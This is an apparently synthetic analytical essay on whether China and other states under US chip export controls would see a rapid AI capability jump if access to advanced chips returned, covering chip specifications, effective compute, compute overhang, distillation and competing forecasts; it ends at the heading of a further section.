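# Capability jumps when states under chip export controls regain access to advanced computing power

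## Chip export controls, computing power and what would count as a jump

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and several other countries ("restricted states"). Developers in these states have kept improving their methods while short of hardware. They could still get more hardware if Washington relaxed its rules, smugglers evaded the controls, or domestic factories expanded. Some analysts expect that the improved methods and new chips would together raise a restricted state's AI capability suddenly, while others expect a slow gain or hardly any. Part of the disagreement comes from loose use of the terms "computing power" and "jump".

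### What an AI chip does

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, chips run text through the model, measure how far its predictions of the next word are from the actual word, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this over trillions of words. Inference is using the finished model to answer questions or do work. Both consist mainly of huge numbers of multiplications and additions, so engineers measure the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation that training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, would need roughly 96 years at full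 speed to do this, so developers divide the job among thousands of chips.

Arithmetic speed helps only if the numbers reach the arithmetic circuits in time. The weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory mounted beside the processor, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read them. In training, a chip processes many tokens each time it reads the weights, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. But when a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time and has to read its weights again for each one. An H100 can read its full 80 gigabytes about 42 times a second. If a model filled that memory at one byte per weight and used every weight for every token, a single user would get at most 42 tokens a second, and the chip would be using about a third of one per cent of its arithmetic speed.

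Operators recover much of the waste by serving many users each time the chip reads the model from memory, but every user's conversation also takes up memory, so both the size and speed of the memory matter. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, and Nvidia reports up to twice the inference performance. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study of chip exports by the think tank Institute for Progress, gives the rule of thumb that arithmetic speed limits training and memory bandwidth limits how fast a model generates answers.

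Chips also need fast links to one another. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they need at least nine H100s, which must exchange partial results for every token. Nvidia's NVLink connections carry up to 900 gigabytes a second per chip, against 64 for a common industry standard, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025) in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, built a 384-chip system to meet this need. Its engineers, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), argue in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* that communication bandwidth now matters as much as arithmetic and memory bandwidth. They have a product to promote, but Nvidia's figures are consistent with this. On one demanding inference task, H200s used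 3.5 times less of their arithmetic capacity when the group grew from 8 to 64 poorly connected chips. Most training jobs do not need such tight connections among large groups of chips, the Institute for Progress notes.

### The controls and the chips built to fit them

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, barred sales to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). The test combined arithmetic performance with link speed, so Nvidia slowed the links of the A100 and H100 from 600 and 900 gigabytes a second to 400 and offered the results to China as the A800 and H800 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test, according to the National Law Review, and based the new rule on total processing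 performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. TrendForce, a market research firm, lists a general threshold of 4,800 and lower ones for chips with high performance for their area. The new rule covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, just under one of the lower thresholds at 2,400. In April 2025 the government also required a licence for the H20 and for chips with similar memory or link bandwidth, though it later approved some H20 sales. In January 2026 it opened case-by-case licensing for the much stronger H200 (Tang and Tran, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026).

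Nvidia weakened each of these China-only chips in whatever the export rules measured at the time. The H800, which DeepSeek used for its language model, had reduced link speed but kept its arithmetic speed. Nvidia cut most of the H20's arithmetic speed but kept its fast memory, so it is weak for training and good for inference. A count of "Nvidia chips in China" that adds the two together is therefore close to meaningless. Separate American rules cover the machines that make advanced chips and, since December 2024, HBM itself, which affects how many chips China can produce at home.

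US chip export controls also restrict states other than China. The October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), extended the licence requirement to several groups of countries, among them Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS presumes approval for most of them, but it presumes denial for Macau and for countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia. Nearly all the data concern China, however. Researchers have tried to count its imported chips, its factories' output and the models its companies release, but there is very little comparable work on Russia or North Korea. Conclusions about "restricted states" are therefore mostly about China, which has a large AI industry and its own chip industry, and they may not apply to states that have neither.

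### Six chips compared

The table gives arithmetic speed for numbers stored in 8 bits. It also converts that speed into H100-equivalents, where one Nvidia H100 counts as one.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | H100-equivalents | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1 | 80 | 3.35 |
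| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 1 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 2.3 | 180–192 | 8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 | 2.3 | 268–288 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | 0.76 | 128 | 3.2 |

The Nvidia speeds come from the Institute for Progress. They are half the speeds in some advertising, because Nvidia also quotes a figure that assumes the chip can skip many of the multiplications. Memory figures for the H100 and H200 come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and those for the Ascend from Blablová and Rahman; the H20's are the commonly quoted specification. For Nvidia's two newest chips, both Blackwell, the ranges cover the figures from both sources. In Huawei's own paper, Zuo and colleagues report that the Ascend processes 6,688 tokens a second per chip and 4.45 tokens a second per trillion operations. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the Ascend's speed, about 1,500.

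H100-equivalents can be used to add up a mixed stock of chips, but they measure only arithmetic speed. A million H20s come to only 150,000 H100-equivalents, yet each H20 reads its memory faster than an H100. The H200 counts the same as the H100, although it is much better at running models for users. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, and a developer that managed to train models this way would get close to seven H100-equivalents from a B300. In late 2025, the Institute for Progress knew of no leading developer doing so at scale.

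The useful speed of Huawei's Ascend chip can be far from its rated speed. On paper it has about 76% of an H100's arithmetic speed, but DeepSeek's researchers put its actual performance at 60%, and McGuire adds that Huawei's chips are less reliable. Yet Zuo and colleagues, running DeepSeek-R1 on their 384-chip system, got more tokens per unit of rated arithmetic than published results show for the H100. Both findings can be right, because Huawei tuned its software for inference with one model, on a system designed for that work. A developer training a new model would not start with that advantage.

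### Effective compute

Chips in a warehouse add no capability. What a developer gets out of them depends on how long they run, how well they run and what methods they run, and **effective compute** combines all of this in one product:

*effective compute = number of chips × speed per chip × running time × utilisation × algorithmic efficiency*

The product of all factors except the last is training compute, the number of operations the chips perform. Utilisation is the fraction of their rated speed that the chips achieve, and it falls when they wait for memory, other chips or repairs. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a method requires than a fixed older one. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is three.

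Suppose a developer runs 50,000 H100s for 90 days at 30% utilisation, performing about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If its methods are three times as efficient as the reference, effective compute is 6.9 × 10²⁶. The developer then obtains another 100,000 chips, but its engineers have never managed a cluster of that size and utilisation drops to 20%. Effective compute for the next 90-day run is about 1.4 × 10²⁷, only double the earlier figure, although the developer has three times as many chips.

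The efficiency factor is the hardest to measure. Ho and colleagues, who credit the concept to earlier work on image recognition, studied about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula that relates a model's errors to its number of parameters and amount of training text, and treated better algorithms as equivalent to increasing both. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate is now dated, and it leaves out everything developers do to a model after the main training run, which has produced much of the recent progress.

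### Compute overhang

**Compute overhang** is capability that existing algorithms could deliver at once if more computing power became available. The term originally referred to a surplus of hardware. In a 2012 essay, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used "computing overhang" to describe how cheap computers might accumulate before anyone knew how to program general intelligence, so that the software would have plenty of hardware to run on as soon as it was written. In a state under export controls, methods accumulate while the hardware to run them is missing.

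The product above implies that several years of algorithmic progress under scarcity do not by themselves make the jump larger when access returns. If a restricted developer's chips quadruple and nothing else changes, its effective compute quadruples, whether its algorithms have improved since the controls began or stayed the same. Better algorithms already improve the small runs that the developer can do under the controls. They add to the jump only if they save more compute in large runs than in small ones, that is, if they are scale-dependent gains.

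A jump could still come from the chips alone if they arrive fast enough. According to McGuire, the compute used for a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. A restricted state that quadrupled its usable computing power in three months would match about a year of growth at the leading companies.

### What counts as a jump

The frontier gap is the number of months by which a country's best models trail the best in the world. A **capability jump** is a period in which those models gain clearly more months of frontier progress than the period lasts. For example, if a country's best model in January matches the world's best from the previous April, the gap is nine months. If its best model in July matches the world's best from March of that year, the gap has shrunk to four months, and the country has made eleven months of frontier progress in six. Had the gap stayed at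 nine months, the country would have made six months of progress in six, which is not a jump.

Measuring a jump requires care with dates, because a country's gap widens by a day every day between releases and shrinks suddenly when a new model comes out. A comparison from just before a release to just after it will therefore show a jump almost every time. A slowdown at the frontier also narrows the gap, even if the follower has not sped up. The definition does not specify a cause, so a country might jump because its researchers found or copied a better method, with no new chips involved.

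People also use "jump" to mean that a country can run many more copies of a model it already has. A large shipment of H20s would help with that, and it may matter a great deal for the country's economy or armed forces, but it doesn't make the best model any better. Others mean faster research, since a laboratory with more chips can try more ideas at once. The resulting gains in algorithmic efficiency improve the best model later, and may take months to appear in any test.

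These effects overlap. A model that gets more computing power for each question can reason for longer and score higher with the same weights, so inference chips can raise measured capability to some extent. Developers also train models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the good attempts. Producing those attempts is inference work, which benefits from fast memory. The Institute for Progress suggests that, as AI systems do more AI research, a lead in inference computing could become the key to a lead in capability.

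## The case that restored chip access would bring a rapid gain

In December 2025 President Donald Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Rush Doshi, who had worked on China at the US National Security Council, called the choice "possibly decisive in the AI race", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), because China is already strong in engineering and electricity generation. On this view China has nearly everything it needs for frontier AI except the chips. Written out in full, the argument is:

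1. Computing power is what holds Chinese developers back, more than money, data or staff.
2. Their methods and researchers are close to the world's best, so they would use new chips well.
3. New chips can go into a few very large clusters instead of many small ones.
4. A developer with such a cluster can train a much better model within months.
5. Therefore China's best models would gain on the frontier quickly, in a capability jump.

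People who hold this view tend to defend one or two of the steps and assume the others.

### What Chinese lab leaders say about chips

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and funded it from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. When an interviewer asked in July 2024 whether he planned to raise outside money, he replied, "Money has never been the problem for us," and said the problem was the bans on shipments of advanced chips. The translation is in *Deepseek*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

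Two years later, while raising money, DeepSeek's founder reportedly made a stronger version of the same complaint at a meeting with investors. According to leaked minutes, he said that all the differences between China and the United States in talent, models and applications came down to computing power. The minutes put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, according to Zhang's report for the business news service Yicai, *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*.

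But money had by then become a problem too, and lifting the export controls would not by itself pay for the chips. Liang said the largest models had about 800 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for each token), against tens of billions for China's most advanced. DeepSeek had just raised about $7 billion, but he said it could not afford to train a model of that size even if it spent the full amount on computing power.

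DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes. Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that the company suspended its next funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online accounts of his remarks. The report makes an outright forgery less likely, but some of the figures could still be wrong.

Executives at rival companies describe a similar shortage. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China. He said American labs could put a huge amount of it into next-generation research, while his team used most of its own to meet existing commitments. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, told the same audience that the gap with America might still be widening, but his remark is weaker evidence of a chip shortage than Lin's. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders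 Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) linked it to America's greater computing power and capital, but in the transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tang's reason was that American companies keep most of their models closed, so China's success with open models makes the gap look smaller than it is.

The complaints continued through the year. In December 2026, MiniMax founder Yan Junjie gave his company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and said limited computing power was the biggest constraint in building it, according to *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

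All these people have a motive to blame chips, because a shortage is a less embarrassing reason for trailing than weak research and helps founders who are asking investors to pay for hardware. Their companies' behaviour is better evidence. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026), an analysis of how Chinese labs keep growing while short of computing power, found that the labs were releasing new models more slowly. DeepSeek also limited how much its users could chat from 15 November, even though most of its hardware had arrived in the two months before the July report on the minutes. Demand from users can evidently take up a large delivery of chips, and chips that are serving users are not available to train a better model.

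The shortage of computing power was sometimes due to a lack of money rather than a lack of chips to buy. Li (2026) reports in *Z.ai's next growth engine starts where compute scarcity ends* that Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, raised its 2026 revenue target after new financing eased its computing bottleneck. If financing could ease the bottleneck, some computing power must have been for sale.

Liang himself named a constraint that more chips would not remove. The Low Down (2026), a newsletter on Asian technology, translated parts of a transcript of the same investor meeting. Asked about post-training, which teaches a model to do useful tasks after its main training run, he said the gap lay mainly in high-quality data annotation. He said American companies had started preparing such data earlier, and that neither money nor chips set the limit on how fast DeepSeek could catch up. He expected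 Chinese companies to handle the problem fairly well within a year. If so, chips that arrived in mid-2026 would have left part of the gap in place for months, but by late 2027 data annotation would no longer be a major obstacle.

### Scarcity and efficient methods

In the 2024 interview, Liang thought Chinese methods were well behind the frontier. He estimated that China's best developers needed four times as much computing power as the world's best to get the same result. They needed twice as much because their model designs and training were weaker, he said, and twice as much again because they learned less from their data.

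According to the 2026 minutes, which are worded far more confidently, DeepSeek achieved comparable results with about one-twentieth of the computing power of the leading American companies. Most of that difference could come from matching older models rather than from a large lead in efficiency. If leading training runs grow 4.2-fold a year and better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer using today's best methods could match a year-old frontier model with about one-twelfth of the compute of today's leading runs, and an 18-month-old one with about one-fortieth. DeepSeek's one-twentieth falls between the two. Both rates are rough, and the minutes may refer to total computing power instead of a single training run. Still, the figure fits a company whose methods are about level with the frontier, and the argument for a rapid gain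 doesn't require them to be better than that.

The chip shortage itself may have helped Chinese developers catch up. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that companies with plenty of computing power feel little pressure to use it well. Engineers in China could not keep adding advanced chips, it says, so they looked for more efficient ways to train models. "Scarcity fosters innovation," the commentary concludes. It adds that China will inevitably learn to make its own leading-edge chips and will then have both ample computing power and efficient algorithms.

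Brookings published this as a criticism of the controls, which it thought might be speeding up China's progress. But defenders of the controls can use part of the same argument. If Chinese engineers already have excellent methods, then chips are the main thing they still lack, and selling them chips looks more dangerous. Brookings was writing about chips made in China, but the same algorithms would run on imported chips.

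The "powerful combination" that Brookings foresaw would make capabilities rise more steeply when chips arrive only if the efficient methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones. It is also uncertain how much innovation came from scarcity. MiniMax offers some evidence that scarcity helped. Yan said that after its team redesigned M4 around the shortage, its efficiency rose 55-fold in two months. But Lin's remarks at the Beijing summit suggest that scarcity may encourage efficiency while discouraging exploration. He said poor developers have to fit their algorithms closely to their hardware, while rich ones sometimes waste chips on useless training runs. He had also just complained that his team had little computing power left for next-generation research.

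Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has said that once someone has proved a method works, Chinese teams can reproduce it within months and often improve on it with very few chips. China may lack enough people willing to take very risky bets on something new. If Yao is right, extra chips could bring Chinese models to the frontier quickly, because the methods for getting there already exist. The chips would do less to move those models past the frontier, so the jump would be limited to roughly the size of the current gap.

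### Putting the chips in one place

Dividing a shipment of chips evenly among China's many AI companies might leave none of them able to train a frontier model. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that Beijing can avoid this. Harithas projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, excluding smuggled chips. In his view, China can compete despite this gap if it puts enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the best American laboratories. He thought China could already assemble a cluster of 100,000 chips, the size used in the largest American training runs at the time, and might keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000.

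He points to institutions that could pool the country's computing power. Since 2022 the government has been building a National Unified Computing Power Network, meant to share computing power nationwide much as a grid shares electricity. In 2023 the Communist Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission, led by a vice premier and answering to the party's top leadership. If the government wanted to give one laboratory first claim on the country's chips, it would have the means to do so.

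A cluster of 100,000 chips could match the American ones in number and still fall far short of them in training, because 1.9 million of Harithas's 4.6 million chips were H20s and a planned successor.

Harithas was also describing a China still under controls. He expected pooling to "hit a wall in the long run", because a single frontier model might need millions of chips by 2030 and China cannot pool chips it does not have. Restored access would ease that limit, so his argument fits the case for a rapid gain quite well. But it also complicates that case, because if Beijing can pool chips at will, it should have done so already, when they were scarcest.

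There is little sign of that in 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked minutes, Huawei allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies. The Yicai report puts DeepSeek's whole stock at the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, a fifth of the cluster Harithas had in mind. Liang told his investors that China had far too many companies building foundation models, which spread resources thin, but he expected competition to reduce them to three or four. He also said the government would not give him "a single cent".

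Companies can build large clusters without waiting for the government, however. Chi and Xu report that Meituan finished training a model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips in June 2026. If one company can gather that many domestic chips, several could probably build large clusters from imported ones, provided they had the money.

### What three institutes conclude about the H200

The H200 is the most concrete case of restored access, and three American policy institutes have argued that selling it in large numbers would help China a great deal. The Institute for Progress concludes that Chinese labs could build training clusters as powerful as the best American ones, though at a higher price, some of which Beijing would probably cover. It also thinks the imports would add to China's supply instead of replacing domestic chips, because Huawei cannot meet demand and the government would keep steering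 buyers towards Chinese chips.

McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that large-scale chip exports in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically for several years. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy makes the strongest claim about capability. Its *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* concludes that exports under the January 2026 rule would "seriously boost" China's frontier AI and let its labs serve far more users. In its main example, which assumes that the chips are concentrated in one company, DeepSeek would have matched the computing power of one of the largest American data centres of early 2026 with less than a third of the chips that the rule might allow.

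IAPS adds that American exporters cannot feasibly check who uses a chip once it is in China, because its owner can move it or rent out access to it. The institute is concerned about military use, but the same problem means that even if Washington licensed sales to fifty separate companies, it would have no reliable way to stop the chips' computing power from being concentrated in one.

These conclusions are better supported for computing power than for capability. Chip counts show how large a cluster China could build, but the conclusion that the cluster would produce a better model depends on the other premises. The H200 also loses value over time. The Institute for Progress expected chips of the H200's generation to remain useful for frontier training throughout 2026, and the H200 itself perhaps for longer, but H200s shipped in 2027 will compete with newer American hardware.

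### Premises that could fail

The premises of this argument are empirical claims that could be wrong. Chips may not be the tightest constraint if money or good training data is still short when they arrive. Chinese methods may work very well at the scale where developers have tried them but less well in much larger training runs. Companies may keep the chips for themselves or use them to serve customers they now turn away.

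The claim about speed is the least supported part of these arguments. It depends on China's absorptive capacity, meaning the power, buildings, networks, software, staff and experience needed to turn chips into trained models. Yao agrees with Doshi that China is strong in electricity and infrastructure, but he lists the software ecosystem among its main bottlenecks. If another premise is only partly true, the gain will be smaller, but delay can eliminate the jump, because the frontier keeps moving while China turns its new chips into a better model.

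## The case that the gain would be slow and partial

People who doubt that a jump would come usually accept that more chips would help China, but they expect capability to rise over years. They argue that Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier partly by borrowing from the leading labs, and so have fewer good methods in reserve than their test scores suggest. They also expect new chips to be spread over many companies, which would have to learn to run bigger clusters than they are used to.

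### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways a lab at that disadvantage could stay competitive: inventing better methods, copying leading labs' methods, or training on their models' outputs. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one, because a method that doubles every lab's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

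Epoch gives the least weight to invention, because testing ideas takes chips and AI labs spend most of their compute on experiments. Labs short of chips do have a reason to take risks on unusual ideas, and DeepSeek has come up with several good ones, but gains that depend on scale favour labs with enough compute for large runs. Richer labs can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that if having less compute produced better ideas, startups with few chips would be leading the field.

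Labs have had more success copying existing systems. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, an academic team came fairly close to matching it with perhaps half the compute. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several labs released similar models within months. Epoch estimates that one of these, DeepSeek-R1, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and, very speculatively, that o1 took ten times as much.

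A lab that copies a method still has to train a model with it. That might take three months, and the frontier advances in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu also use far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so evidently they still have to find out for themselves what works, despite copying. American labs copy too. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

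The remaining method is training on a stronger model's outputs, loosely called distillation, which Epoch thinks helps the most. About 4 billion tokens were enough to pass much of R1's ability to smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The savings are hard to measure. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. Epoch's "weak guess" is that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller without closing it.

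Epoch concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though it admits its evidence is thin. This conclusion alone is a weak argument against a jump. If compute explains most of the gap, more compute should close it, and Epoch agrees that competing would become easier. The case for a slow and partial gain therefore depends on what happens to the benefits of distillation when the chips arrive.

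### Borrowed capability

A lab that trains on a stronger model's outputs may gain less from new chips than its performance suggests. Suppose the lab has a tenth of the frontier's training compute but performs as though it had half, and its own methods are only as good as the frontier's. The fivefold saving then comes from the stronger model's outputs, and it shrinks as the lab catches up with that model. With ten times the chips, the lab would end up roughly level with the frontier, so its effective compute would double. An outsider who attributed the saving to better methods might instead expect its effective compute to grow tenfold, to five times the frontier's.

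A lab that regained access to advanced chips would still improve, and if it caught up with its competitors within a few months, that would count as a capability jump. But the existing gap would limit the size of the jump, and if that gap were measured with tests that overstate the lab's capabilities, the lab's methods would look better than they are.

There is good evidence that some tests overstate a model's ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the tests for which DeepSeek had reported results, the model was about as good as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's tests, some of which were not public, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting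 programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI is part of the government that imposes the chip controls, but it had committed to its set of tests beforehand.

Zhipu placed its GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives it 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, and rates it overall as similar to an American model released six months earlier.

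The same problem affects claims that China has almost caught up. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3% in October. That figure depends heavily on the tests used, and it doesn't translate into a lag in months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, compared two indexes after Moonshot, another Chinese lab, released Kimi K3 in July. K3 trailed the US frontier by about a month and a half on an index weighted towards coding and agent tasks, and by four to five months on Epoch's broader index.

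None of this shows that distillation is the cause, because a lab that trains its models heavily for popular tests would produce the same pattern without using an American model.

### How much distillation contributes

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

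In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs. It reported more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together got 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. He judges that DeepSeek's share would have had a negligible effect. Nobody outside the labs knows how much more they took unnoticed, or from other American models. But on these figures, the argument that Chinese labs borrow their capability from American models applies much better to MiniMax than to DeepSeek, the subject of most of the debate.

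The best reply to the argument concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model's good attempts at problems. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that the big improvements come from this stage, where a model has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's answers (distilled data) are of little use beyond giving it a convenient start. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that a model could learn to reason without that start, though less efficiently. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that uses distillation, so he knows the method first-hand and has some interest in defending it.

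Lambert agrees that distillation is losing importance. In a later note, *How distillation is used today*, he says it helps most when a lab enters a new field, and that the lab then goes through a long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

Chinese labs may have more skill of their own than the borrowing argument allows. If so, chips would be worth more to them. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute", because a lab that can't buy enough chips can pay for output generated on another lab's chips. Some new chips would only replace that purchased output. But most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes to generating the model's own attempts at tasks, which a lab can't get from a rival. New chips would let it generate more of them.

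American companies could also shut off the supply by keeping their best models for internal use. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that this would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent labs most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

### Many companies, expensive chips

*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives another reason to expect a modest gain. The group estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. Like Harithas, it looks at how much compute a single project controls. OpenAI had 5 to 10% of the world total and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China's stock doubled and each Chinese company kept its current share of it, DeepSeek would have about 2%.

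The group also tentatively estimated that Chinese companies paid around 60% more for compute than they would have without the controls. Removing that penalty would let a company with a fixed budget buy 1.6 times as much compute, a one-time gain equal to about four months of growth in the compute used for leading training runs. The gain would be larger for a company that had money but couldn't buy chips at any price. But Chinese companies were spending only about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025.

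Beijing could, however, pool the chips, as it does in a scenario by the AI Futures Project. China starts to concentrate its compute in 2026, until one national project has 10% of the world's total. The leading American company has 15 to 20%, and China stays three to six months behind through 2028. If enforcement of the controls remained mediocre, the group expected a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030, a large gain for China spread over three years. But the forecast assumes that China's share of the world's chips stays about the same through 2027, so it is little guide to what would happen if China suddenly gained many more.

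China's planned $295 billion national grid of data centres would run mostly on Chinese chips and exclude foreign ones, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out*. The grid is therefore unlikely to be used to pool imported Nvidia chips. China's existing computing power is also poorly coordinated. An executive said at a conference in November that surplus and shortage existed at the same time, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026).

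The better reply is that private control of computing capacity is concentrated, even though the data centres look very scattered. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centres belonging to over 60 operators, but a single company leases a fifth of the national capacity of 24 gigawatts. Much of that capacity is surely used for work other than training AI.

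### Years without large clusters

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of what happens when a rule caps the size of training runs for several years and is then lifted. In the catch-up model, labs leap to where they would have been without the cap. In the other, they resume at the old rate from where they stopped and never recover the lost time. The essay places the truth somewhere in between, but argues that a full catch-up is less likely because labs learn from experience. A lab would do better at a run of 10²⁸ FLOP if it had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though the essay leaves open how much better.

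A lab cut off from advanced chips would also have missed the benefits of having better models, which bring in revenue for bigger training runs, attract researchers and investors, and speed up work on the next model. *Against argument from overhang risk* adds that many of these steps have to happen in order, so using up a compute overhang could take nearly as long as ordinary progress would have.

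Both essays discuss a pause on AI development in general, so their arguments are weaker when applied to China. While Chinese labs lacked computing power, American labs did large training runs and Nvidia kept improving its chips. A Chinese lab that regains access can buy the newer hardware, read what others have published and hire people who worked at American labs, as Tencent did with Yao Shunyu. Hiring is limited because American labs pay much more and, according to Epoch, the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay.

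Chinese labs have still been able to train models at large scale. Meituan did a training run on 50,000 chips, and Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters, is almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4. The labs have therefore lost only some of the feedback that comes from large training runs, and the loss probably differs a lot between companies. RAND suggests that DeepSeek's efficiency may come partly from a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s that it acquired before the controls, and younger labs never had that chance to learn.

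One reader commenting on *Cruxes for overhang* argued that scarcity fosters innovation because researchers who expect no more compute look for different methods from those who expect twice as much next year, and a few of these methods might scale well. The essay's author doubted that the big labs were neglecting such methods. Only experiments at different scales can settle this.

History offers the sceptics some support. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for cases in which a technology advanced rapidly after a period of restraint, and its short answer was "No". Land speed records were a partial exception, but the rapid gains didn't last. A commenter on AI Impacts objected that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper regardless. The objection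 is fair, and it applies better to export controls than to a pause.

### The possibility of a breakthrough

Epoch allows one large exception to its conclusion. Reasoning models raised efficiency far more than most inventions do, and another advance that large could let a lab with much less compute reach the frontier, or pass it if new chips arrived at the same time. OpenAI, one of the richest labs, invented reasoning models, but the next such idea might not come from a rich lab.

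But a Chinese lead built on one idea might be short. Epoch repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, and an American lab that copied a Chinese method could run it on more chips. The lead would last longer if the inventor kept its method secret. Chinese labs have published a lot so far, but Alibaba already keeps its best models closed.

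## The case that relaxing controls changes little or slows China's own chip industry

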